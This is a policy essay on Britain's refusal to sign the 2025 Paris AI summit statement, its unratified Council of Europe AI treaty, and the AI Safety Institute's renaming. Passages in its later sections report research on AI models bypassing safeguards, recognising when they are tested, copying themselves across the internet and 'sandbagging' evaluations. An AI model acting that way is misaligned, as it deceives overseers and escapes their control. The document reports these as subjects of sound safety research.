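Britain's record on a binding treaty is a fair test of whether it wanted practical arrangements for governing AI internationally. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Shabana Mahmood, then lord chancellor in the same Labour government, signed it for Britain in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Law Gazette reported that she called it "a major step".

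The convention was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and it commits states to safeguards, but it is not very precise. Commentators quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* said that it had no enforcement mechanisms and left loopholes. Five months before Paris, the government had therefore been willing to sign a legally binding agreement that critics considered weak.

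Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it, so it is not a party to it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three members.

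Parallel Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) records that in March 2025, five weeks after the Paris refusal, a peer asked the government about its plan for ratifying the convention, quoting a Ministry of Justice report that referred to future ratification. On 23 June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify and whether it was time to champion binding obligations instead of voluntary ones. Baroness Lloyd gave no date but said the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations, and left states broad discretion over how to apply it.

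Her answer is in some tension with the objection of February 2025. The minister was praising a text for how little it prescribed, sixteen months after the government had turned down another for being insufficiently practical. A flexible text can still be clear, however, since a treaty can state a duty clearly and let each country choose how to meet it.

The delay is weak evidence about Britain's motives in Paris, because almost every other signatory has delayed too. Canada and Japan are a more telling comparison, because both signed the convention on 11 February 2025, the day of the Paris Statement, and also signed the statement. They evidently saw no conflict between wanting binding rules and endorsing a loose declaration.

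### Vague texts are cheap to sign

The main argument against the official reason is that signing a non-binding text carries almost no risk, however vague the text is. But refusing risked upsetting the French hosts and invited questions about Britain's standing. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned that refusing without a clear explanation might undermine any claim to be the standard-bearer for trustworthy AI. A government weighing these risks would normally sign and then push for something better at the next meeting.

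Governments usually sign such statements even when the text is unclear, as Australia did. It sat on the summit's steering committee and took part in its working groups, so it knew how little they had settled. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presents the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

The best reply is that loose commitments can become firm ones. The Global Digital Compact, which the declaration mentions, included a promise in September 2024 to start a panel and a dialogue, and within a year the General Assembly had created both. A careful government might therefore want to know what it would mean to "align" existing governance efforts, and under whose direction, before signing. Britain also had more at stake than Australia because it had created the summits, and its signature would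 have helped to confirm a change of course that left the next summit off the list of milestones.

This reply makes the official reason believable, but it is more convincing for some passages than for others. Britain had already accepted the UN panel and dialogue, and it let the resolution creating them pass. The promise to align governance efforts was therefore the only new governance commitment that could have developed into something firmer, and it took up half a sentence and put no one in charge. Britain could have asked for clearer wording, but no minister has said that it did.

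## The objection that the text did not address national security

The Paris Statement, as published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, does not contain the words "security", "misuse", "weapons", "cyber", "crime", "threat" or "control". Britain's complaint that the text did not sufficiently address national security is therefore an accurate description of it. The complaint about global governance is harder to verify, because the statement has a full paragraph on that subject.

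### What the signatories wrote about safety

Readers "had to squint to find anything safety related", according to Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. The word "safety" appears four times in the declaration: once in the name of the Bletchley summit, once in the long list of subjects for "global reflection", and twice in paragraph 5, where the signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praise the first two summits for their part in international cooperation.

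The declaration uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" twice. The word "secure" is its closest reference to security, but it describes AI systems, not the protection of a country from people who use those systems against it.

Only paragraph 5, which is 69 words long, is devoted to safety. It contains the statement's only use of the word "risks", referring to risks "to information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. Hostile states run disinformation campaigns, so this subject bears on national security, and the signatories did not ignore security altogether. But they promise only to "keep addressing" these risks, without saying how. None of the three projects for delivering the statement's priorities is about safety, although one, the public interest platform, is meant to support audits.

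A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so a defender of the French organisers could argue that national security was outside its scope. This argument is sound for military uses but weak for terrorism and crime, because someone who gets help with a pathogen from a commercial chatbot is misusing a civil product. The Bletchley Declaration had the same civil scope and still warned of deliberate misuse and loss of control.

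The omission dates from at least 30 January. The safety passages are the same in the draft of that date printed by Transformer, the AI Action Summit draft that circulated in Brussels on 7 February, and the published text. If Britain asked for stronger wording in the last twelve days, these passages did not change as a result. Such a request would probably have met resistance, because Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer.

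Paragraph 1, in which the signatories describe their approach as "focusing on open AI models", could have worried security officials. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. This helps researchers, but a developer cannot monitor what people do with the copies or recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. A government preoccupied with misuse might not want to endorse open models in a text that leaves out this drawback, which would fit Feryal Clark's remark that Britain disagreed with parts of the declaration. But the signatories added "in compliance with countries frameworks", which lets each government set its own limits. No minister has mentioned the passage, so it is only a possible source of the disagreement.

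### The dangers British officials had in mind

Ministers did not say what the "harder questions" were when they explained the refusal. Three days later, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed "serious AI risks with security implications": help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also named loss of human control as a danger in a speech that day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He did not mention the Paris Statement, so readers have to infer the connection between this list and the refusal.

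The best guide to the evidence at the time is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed under Yoshua Bengio. They finished writing it on 5 December 2024 and published it on 29 January 2025.

The worry about chemical and biological weapons is that a capable model could supply knowledge that otherwise takes years of training to acquire. AI developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around the refusals. Kyle said in Munich that models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that testers at AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every model they examined.

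Bengio's experts described experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company had raised its own rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". But Bengio's experts noted that building such a weapon would still require substantial further resources and expertise. They could not assess the danger fully because much of the relevant research is classified.

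Kyle went further than the scientists on cyber-attacks, saying that state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses in systems. The *International AI Safety Report* stated that state-sponsored groups were exploring the use of AI to survey their targets, and that current models could handle low- and medium-complexity tasks. Researchers had built systems that found and exploited some flaws on their own and, with human help, discovered a previously unknown one in widely used software. The experts did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

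Crime was the best documented of the four dangers, though the police, rather than the intelligence services, usually handle it. The experts counted scams and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse among the harms already well established. Kyle cited the theft of $25 million by attackers who used live deepfakes on a video call.

Loss of control was the most speculative risk. It means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio's experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not do this, but they were divided about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. Kyle was less tentative and said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Yet the government's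 one-sentence list in the press release omits loss of control, as does the version that Kyle (2025) sent to Chi Onwurah on 24 February. The government seems to have been less sure that loss of control was a security matter than that weapons, hacking and crime were.

Most of the dangers on the list were government concerns before the refusal, which weakens the suspicion that officials assembled the list to justify it, even though all these statements came afterwards. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute, under its former name, tested publicly available models in the areas of cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Only crime was missing from that programme. The government had been funding work on the other dangers for at least ten months before the summit, under two prime ministers of different parties.

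The UK government had also given the other governments the evidence. Kyle (2025) reminded Onwurah in a letter of 29 January that Britain had commissioned the safety report and that AISI hosted its secretariat. The title of the government's announcement that day, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, shows that officials expected the summit to draw on the report. Kyle and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, wrote in a joint foreword that "Safety brings trust!" and that the report laid the foundation for important discussions at the summit.

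The Paris Statement does not mention the report. Noting it in a sentence would have committed nobody to anything, and the experts who advised on it included nominees from France, India and China. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* called it telling that the declaration contained no substantial safety commitments although the report had just come out. The organisers also gave the report little room at the event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that it was discussed in a back room, while companies and researchers presented work on emerging security threats in hotels around the city.

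The best evidence that Britain had a real grievance is that the final text did not mention the scientific report on AI's dangers, which Britain had paid for and France had publicly supported. However, nothing shows that Britain asked for the report to be mentioned, and no minister complained about the omission.

The evidence has become stronger since, at least for misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covered research published before December 2025. By then, several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report's experts still judged that existing systems could not escape human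 control, but models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which brought it closer to the British list. This later evidence does not show what ministers thought in February 2025, but it does mean that the subjects missing from the Paris Statement were lasting concerns.

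### Experts who also found the text weak

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was in Paris for the summit and told Sky News that he and others concerned about AI safety were "pretty disappointed". Carroll reported him as saying that the signatories' only account of how they would achieve safety was that they would have an open and inclusive process, "which is completely meaningless". That is a fair paraphrase of paragraph 2, in which the signatories credit the summit with an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach that will enable AI to be" safe and secure, among other things. They do not explain how including more people would make a model harder to misuse.

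Russell judges such texts by a demanding standard. In an AFP interview before the summit, published by Hong Kong's The Standard, he called for "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm from AI systems. No declaration by 58 governments would have provided such guarantees, and the Bletchley Declaration did not provide them either.

Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. She said the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms", according to Computer Weekly. Her institute had already called the declaration "not strong enough" on 10 February, as UKTN reported in *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). The government gave its reasons a day later, so the institute was not simply repeating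 them.

*'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) quotes two others who agreed. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, said the text did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said it was weak and did not address security threats. The article also quotes Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, who offered a more ordinary explanation for the text's weakness. When so many countries draft a text together, she said, they look for the lowest common denominator and often end up with platitudes.

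These critics support Britain's view that the text was inadequate, but they did not all think the same things were missing. Marcus wanted companies to answer for the harm they cause. Leslie was also worried about unequal access to computing power and digital infrastructure. Those are arguments for regulation and redistribution, neither of which the British government had asked for. Tegmark came closest to the official objection, and he was the only one of the five to say that the text's weakness had "led countries not to sign". He gave no source for this, and he had an interest in believing it because, as CSIS noted, his own institute had urged countries not to sign.

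Herbie Bradley, the former AISI employee who called the draft a set of platitudes, told Transformer that it had nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems, a complaint that closely matched British security concerns. But his suggestion that Britain should "strongly consider" declining to sign depended on whether the Americans declined. A British official could have shared both his opinion of the text and his reason for refusing, but told the public only about the problems with the text.

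Not every expert regretted the missing passages. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, went further in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, arguing that Britain and the United States should have signed in order to marginalise speculative dangers. Yet he shared most of the concerns on the British list. He counts AI-assisted biological weapons and cyber-attacks among the real risks, and he praised AISI for testing for them.

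### Doubts about the explanation

The biggest weakness in the British case is that nobody outside the negotiations has seen the wording Britain wanted. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the government pushed for a passage on security and failed to get it, or noticed the omission only when it needed a reason not to sign. In the government's defence, publishing its proposals would have exposed a disagreement with France, a close ally it was trying not to offend.

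That defence applies to what negotiators said to each other, but not to the dangers themselves, since Kyle listed them publicly three days later. The press office could have named them on 11 February in one extra sentence, which would have given the phrase "harder questions" a specific meaning.

Britain could also have signed and stated a reservation. Governments often do this at the United Nations, where they join a consensus and then explain their objections. Kyle could have endorsed the Paris Statement, said he regretted that it contained nothing on weapons or cyber-attacks, and kept Britain alongside its European neighbours and three of its Five Eyes partners.

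The best argument for refusing to sign, rather than signing with a reservation, is that hardly anyone notices a reservation. Newspapers would have reported only that Britain had signed, whereas refusing immediately drew attention to the gap on national security. But this kind of protest only works if the government says what should change, which it did not do.

A state that worries about security might also prefer a weak text to none. In paragraph 5 of the declaration, China and 57 other states praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety. That praise was valuable to the UK, which had started the summits, and a British signature could have helped to keep AI safety on the agenda until the next meeting.

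However, the statement was going to exist whether Britain signed it or not, so Britain did not face that choice. The text kept its praise for Bletchley even after Britain refused. Britain had to decide whether signing would do more good than refusing, and there is a reasonable argument for refusing. If the founder of the safety summits endorses a text with almost nothing on safety, other governments may conclude that this is now enough. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, called the statement "actively harmful" and said that Britain had given the right reason for refusing it. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, thought the refusal could be interpreted as a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy.

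Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI complicates this argument, although he too was disappointed by Paris. He thought it would be a mistake to put extreme risks back into a broad summit alongside inclusion and economic growth, because the results would be watered down, and he wanted separate channels for security. If he is right, a broad declaration was the wrong place for the harder questions, and their absence was a weak reason for refusing to sign it. The omission does not seem to have lowered the British government's opinion of the summit for long. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, wrote of the "success" of the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, though forewords are usually polite.

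Finally, "national security" can refer to a state's freedom to develop AI for its own defence. On this interpretation, Britain wanted to avoid a text that might restrict its armed forces or arms companies, rather than to secure a stronger one. That would fit the Number 10 spokesman's remark about "opportunity and security". *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* criticised the prominence of military AI across the summit agenda. The declaration also mentions humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which is odd in a text about civil technology.

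Still, the statement contains little that would worry a defence ministry. The footnote excludes military uses, and the signatories do not call for limits on any weapon. France, a nuclear power with a large arms industry, wrote the text, and Ukraine signed it in the middle of a war. The government had also described AI as a challenge to national security, not as a capability that Britain wanted to protect. The best argument for the defence interpretation is that civil and military AI are hard to separate, since armed forces buy or adapt commercial models, and norms of openness and transparency for civil AI could spread to military AI.

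## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute three days later

Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (still AISI) on 14 February 2025, in a speech to the Munich Security Conference, a meeting on defence and foreign policy. Britain had just refused to sign a text that it said neglected national security, so the new name seemed to support that explanation. How strongly it does so depends on what else changed at AISI and when the government decided on the new name.

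### What Kyle announced in Munich

Kyle announced a criminal misuse team within AISI. The team would study crime and security problems with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month the government had set out plans to outlaw possession of AI tools designed to make such images, and it presented the new team as support for the planned law.

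Kyle said in his Munich speech that AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, on "dual-use" capabilities, meaning scientific skills that serve both civilian research and weapons-making. Ten days later, in his letter to Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote in the present tense that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory, so some of this work may have begun before the speech.

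Kyle had also given AISI a leading role in testing models from any country, whether openly released or closed. It would share the results with allies but not with the public. He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, and had earlier cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as an example of sudden innovation, so he may have had Chinese models in mind. AISI had planned to examine both kinds of model since its foundation, and only the emphasis on country of origin was new. Kyle assured companies that the tests were not a barrier to market access or innovation.

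On the same day, the government published an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had arranged the agreement, under which the two sides would explore how AI could improve public services and help scientists. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the agreement was not exclusive and that neither side mentioned money. Britain would also use Anthropic's data on how people use Claude at work to plan for changes in the economy.

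The agreement was separate from AISI's testing, but it was awkward because one part of the government was partnering with a company whose products another part examined for dangers. The Stack's *UK gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* pointed out that AISI had tested a Claude model before its release only a few months earlier.

The Anthropic agreement had little to do with national security, but it helps explain the government's language about Paris. On 11 February a Number 10 spokesman said that the Paris Statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and nobody explained the phrase. The announcements of 14 February paired a security institute with a deal to spread AI through public services. Kyle told his audience that "Security and innovation go hand in hand" and that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". On this view, the government wanted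 to study severe dangers so that people would trust AI enough to use it, and the Paris Statement contained very little about those dangers.

### A new focus or the old one

The government was inconsistent about whether it was announcing a change. In the press release Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs it, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Yet in the same release the government called the announcement a "reset" and said that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of the British approach to AI "from today".

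Ten days later, Kyle (2025) used calmer wording in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He said that national security would "continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name better reflected the priorities AISI's staff had "always focussed on".

Kyle was just as inconsistent on bias and freedom of speech. The press release's wording, that AISI "will not focus" on either, sounds like a decision, while the written statement's wording, that its work "doesn't centre on" them, sounds like a description of what it had been doing all along. His letter to Onwurah, dated the same day as the written statement, again used "will not focus".

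Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias in AI if AISI no longer did, and had received no reply when his article came out. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting the technology responsibly. He did not say that either programme would test the most capable models for bias.

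AISI remained concerned about loss of human control after it was renamed, although some early reports suggested otherwise. Meyer, who first published before Kyle raised the danger in Munich, wrote that AISI no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for AI "running amok". Kyle raised the danger again near the end of his letter to Onwurah, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". Hogarth, in a comment reproduced in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, said AISI still took seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems", meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

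### What AISI did under its old name

AISI's early publications partly support Hogarth. Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in November 2023 from the Frontier AI Taskforce. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It argued that only governments could test AI for national security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. By May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser.

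The UK government founded AISI to cover much more than security. Its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper set four priorities for testing: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. DSIT listed biased outputs and "systemic discrimination" under effects on society.

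AISI acted on this part of its remit by testing whether a language model gave different career advice to teenagers of different class and sex, in an experiment described in a February 2024 paper (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Researchers wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers, varied the parents' occupations, and had the model recommend a career as a friend might. One of these teenagers liked French and history. If the profile mentioned affluent parents, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers and work as a historian in only 4%. With less affluent parents, diplomacy fell to 13% and work as a historian rose to 74%.

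The researchers also repeated an earlier study of image generators on newer models, and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes persisted. AISI said at the time that it was expanding its tests of AI's effects on society. It had put Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in charge of them.

This broader work continued after Labour came to power, with Kyle as the responsible minister. In autumn 2024 AISI invited researchers to apply for grants in "systemic AI safety", the study of what happens when many people and organisations start to depend on AI. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* suggested misinformation and labour market changes as topics. The fund was worth £8.5 million in total, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, and the first phase was to support around 20 projects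 with up to £200,000 each.

In November 2024, three months before the renaming, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had tested 16 models. They listed "impacts on society" among its subjects, alongside cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous AI and safeguards, but also wrote that AISI concentrated on "the gravest of risks".

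Kyle's claim of continuity is therefore right about weapons, hacking and loss of control, all of which AISI had worked on from the beginning. It is misleading about bias: "doesn't centre on" is defensible, because bias was never the centre of AISI's work, but AISI had designed and run a test for it and published the results. On freedom of speech, Kyle was mostly ruling out something that AISI had not set out to do. None of these documents gave AISI a role in policing speech, and the nearest subjects were disinformation and political manipulation.

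### What AISI has done since

The first edits to AISI's website came immediately. Politico, as quoted by Transformer, found that the site had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models. The site had also dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and to AI "harming individual welfare".

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives a fuller picture. techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, described the agenda as recently published in early May, less than three months after the speech. It sets out six areas of risk. Comparing them with AISI's earlier plans shows what moved, what grew and what disappeared:

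| Subject | Before the renaming | Research agenda of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tested | Separate area |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Part of "dual-use science", with details withheld |
| Loss of control | Tested, under autonomous systems | Separate area |
| Crime | Planned tests for cyber-crime | Separate area, with the Home Office |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of societal impacts | Separate area, "human influence" |
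| Effects on jobs and essential services | Grants to outside researchers | Separate area, "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Tested | Not among the six areas |

Most of the work on society continued under new headings. AISI called societal resilience a new activity for 2025 and planned to study overreliance on AI, threats to infrastructure and disruption in the labour market. Its researchers on human influence still wanted to know whether career advice from AI helps or harms people, but did not list comparing the advice by class or sex among their aims.

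AISI also expanded its work on loss of control. Its staff had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help. They also planned to look for "sandbagging", where a model performs badly in a test to hide what it can do. Loss of control is very different from ordinary crime or espionage, and it is what many researchers have in mind when they talk about AI safety.

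The criminal misuse team had a slower start than Kyle's speech implied. By May it had worked with government partners on a set of questions about how to commit crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company, to see which models would answer. But AISI was still advertising in July for someone to lead this work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), so Kyle had apparently announced the team in February without having found anyone to run it.

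AISI's spending is a better guide to its priorities than its new name. Its largest known grant scheme since the renaming funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* states the aim as reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* reported that the scheme began with £15 million and funders including Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. By February 2026 the scheme had grown to £27 million, and the AI Security Institute (2026) had chosen 60 projects.

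In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so the institute had not shrunk into a small crime-fighting unit. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

AISI did not get legal power. Ilott and Leung had written in November 2024 that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. According to Transformer, Kyle told the Times on the weekend before the Paris summit that he would make companies' voluntary testing agreements mandatory and was confident Donald Trump would not object. Five months later, an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute.

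This delay matters more than the choice between "safety" and "security". In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name but left testing voluntary. If it had become more worried about dangerous models, a natural response would have been to require companies to submit them for testing.

In July 2026 the government of Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor, divided DSIT's functions among other departments. It moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The word "safety" also returned to official language. When Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair that September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praising her experience of "AI safety and security".

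### How people took it

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the loss of work on bias. He told Meyer that a "more pared back approach" might leave a range of harms unaddressed, including harms the government had promised to tackle through AISI. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. This was awkward for Kyle, who had justified the new focus partly as a way to build public confidence. UKTN reported that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also objected.

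The AI Now Institute, an American research body, was more worried about military use of AI. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI in defence. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries can extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI might investigate this, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" carried out "under the banner of security". She wanted independent evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry.

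Khlaaf's warning raises the possibility that when the government cited "security" in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, it meant freedom to use AI for defence. The Munich announcements only weakly support this reading, because Kyle asked the defence laboratory to help assess what AI models could do and did not announce any military use of them. Khlaaf's point about industry was harder to dismiss on the day of the Anthropic agreement, although her statement did not mention the agreement.

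Others thought the name mattered less than the work. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." MacKenzie published the comment for the group in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Carson's view has held up fairly well, since most of the work continued.

Many journalists saw the renaming as a message to Washington. Meyer described it as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump and linked it to the UK's refusal to sign the Paris declaration. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the refusal the "first indication" of a change in strategy and the new name the next step. Axios noted that JD Vance had told the summit the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

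Transformer's newsletter described the renaming as primarily an attempt to "suck up to Trump", but approved of it. It argued that governments had mixed concerns about bias with concerns about catastrophe, and that Republicans had then rejected both because they disliked the focus on bias. Dropping bias, it said, would make it easier to work on the worst dangers. If that is right, the government could have renamed the institute to please Washington and still made it more concerned with severe risks than before.

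The suspicion about Trump rests mostly on Kyle's statement that the institute's scientists would have nothing to do with free speech or discrimination. The new American administration held strong views on both subjects, and Kyle did not need to exclude them in order to focus on weapons and hackers. However, he kept loss of control as a concern and promised to test models from every country, including the United States. The UK also renamed its institute before the US did. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the US was still preparing a new name for its own AI Safety Institute in late May 2025. The UK therefore could not have copied the American change, though it may have anticipated it.

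### What the renaming proves about Paris

The government has not said when it decided on the new name. It had chosen it by 13 February, when Axios reported the name, citing unnamed sources, and printed a statement from Kyle. Meyer's article went online at one minute past midnight London time on 14 February, which suggests that the government had sent journalists the details under embargo.

That leaves about two days after the refusal. Ministers could have chosen a new name in that time, but they are much less likely to have arranged a joint team with the Home Office, negotiated an agreement with Anthropic and prepared a speech for a major conference. Some of the package was almost certainly under way before Britain refused to sign.

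The new name could have been a late addition. Ilott and Leung gave no hint of it in November, and on the day the UK refused to sign, a Number 10 spokesman was still promising that "safety is baked into AI from the outset". He may not have known what Kyle was about to announce, or the name may not yet have been decided.

If the plan came first, the government did not invent its interest in security to explain the refusal. But ministers who were about to relaunch their AI policy around security would have looked inconsistent if, three days earlier, they had signed a text that hardly mentioned it. National security may therefore have been a real reason for refusing, but partly because ministers were worried about their own message. That would help to explain why no minister could point to a sentence that Britain wanted changed. This is a guess, and no official has described the decision this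 way.

Kyle did not mention the refusal to sign in Munich or in his written statement, and the press release mentioned the Paris summit only to date the speech. This does not fit well with the possibility that the new name was chosen after the refusal to make a thin explanation look more solid, because a minister with that aim would presumably have mentioned the refusal.

His silence about Paris in the letter to Onwurah is harder to explain on either account. She had asked him in the Commons on 12 February to elaborate on the national security concerns. Twelve days later he wrote to her about AI and national security and listed the dangers that worried him, but did not mention Paris. If the refusal and the renaming belonged to one policy, the letter was the obvious place to say so. But its purpose was to tell her committee about AISI, so he may not have been answering her Commons question.

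The decision to drop bias may be better evidence of why Britain did not sign in Paris than the word "security" is. The Paris Statement combined safety, ethics, inclusion and access to AI, while the British government was separating security from some of those subjects at home. The government might well have disliked the combination, which would fit Feryal Clark's remark that there were areas Britain "didn't quite agree with". But Kyle had only moved responsibility for bias to other programmes, and the Paris text deals more with access to AI than with discrimination by it.

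Even a sincere concern about security does not explain why Britain had to refuse to sign. Canada signed the Paris Statement and kept the name of its own AI Safety Institute. In October 2026 the two governments renewed their 2024 partnership on the science of AI safety as a partnership on AI security. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share findings on the risks of frontier AI, using Five Eyes channels for the sensitive ones. Canada evidently took these risks seriously enough for Britain to trust it with intelligence on them, yet it had signed the Statement.

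## Critics and supporters outside Parliament

Most people outside Parliament who commented on Britain's refusal did so on 11 or 12 February, before Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute or listed the dangers that worried him. They had little information beyond a few short remarks from unnamed spokespeople. Critics mainly complained that the government had not explained itself, or that it was squandering the reputation Britain had earned at Bletchley Park. Some people thought the Paris Statement hardly mattered. Some in business supported the refusal, though for different reasons from the government's.

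### Had Britain explained itself?

The BBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had read the declaration and found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". A Times article, reproduced by Storyfa as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, included more of his comment. He pointed out that only a week earlier the government had said it wanted people to use AI responsibly and in line with society's values, and he hoped the decision was not "a rejection of the vital governance AI needs".

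Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

The simplest reply is that the government did give reasons, but some critics commented before it had. Computer Weekly reported that neither government had given its exact reasons, so Tennison was probably commenting before the press statement about "practical clarity" came out. The story was changing quickly that day. In one version of its report, The Guardian said that Britain had not immediately explained its refusal, and a few paragraphs later cited a government source who said the declaration wasn't strong enough on security.

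Officials probably had time to prepare a better explanation. According to UKTN, Politico had reported on 10 February, citing sources familiar with the matter, that Britain would not sign. If those sources were right, the government had at least a day to write an explanation, but the prime minister's spokesman still began on the 11th with a remark about the national interest.

Birtwistle was looking for a passage in the declaration that the government disagreed with, but both of the government's stated objections were to things the declaration left out. If those were its only objections, there was no such passage.

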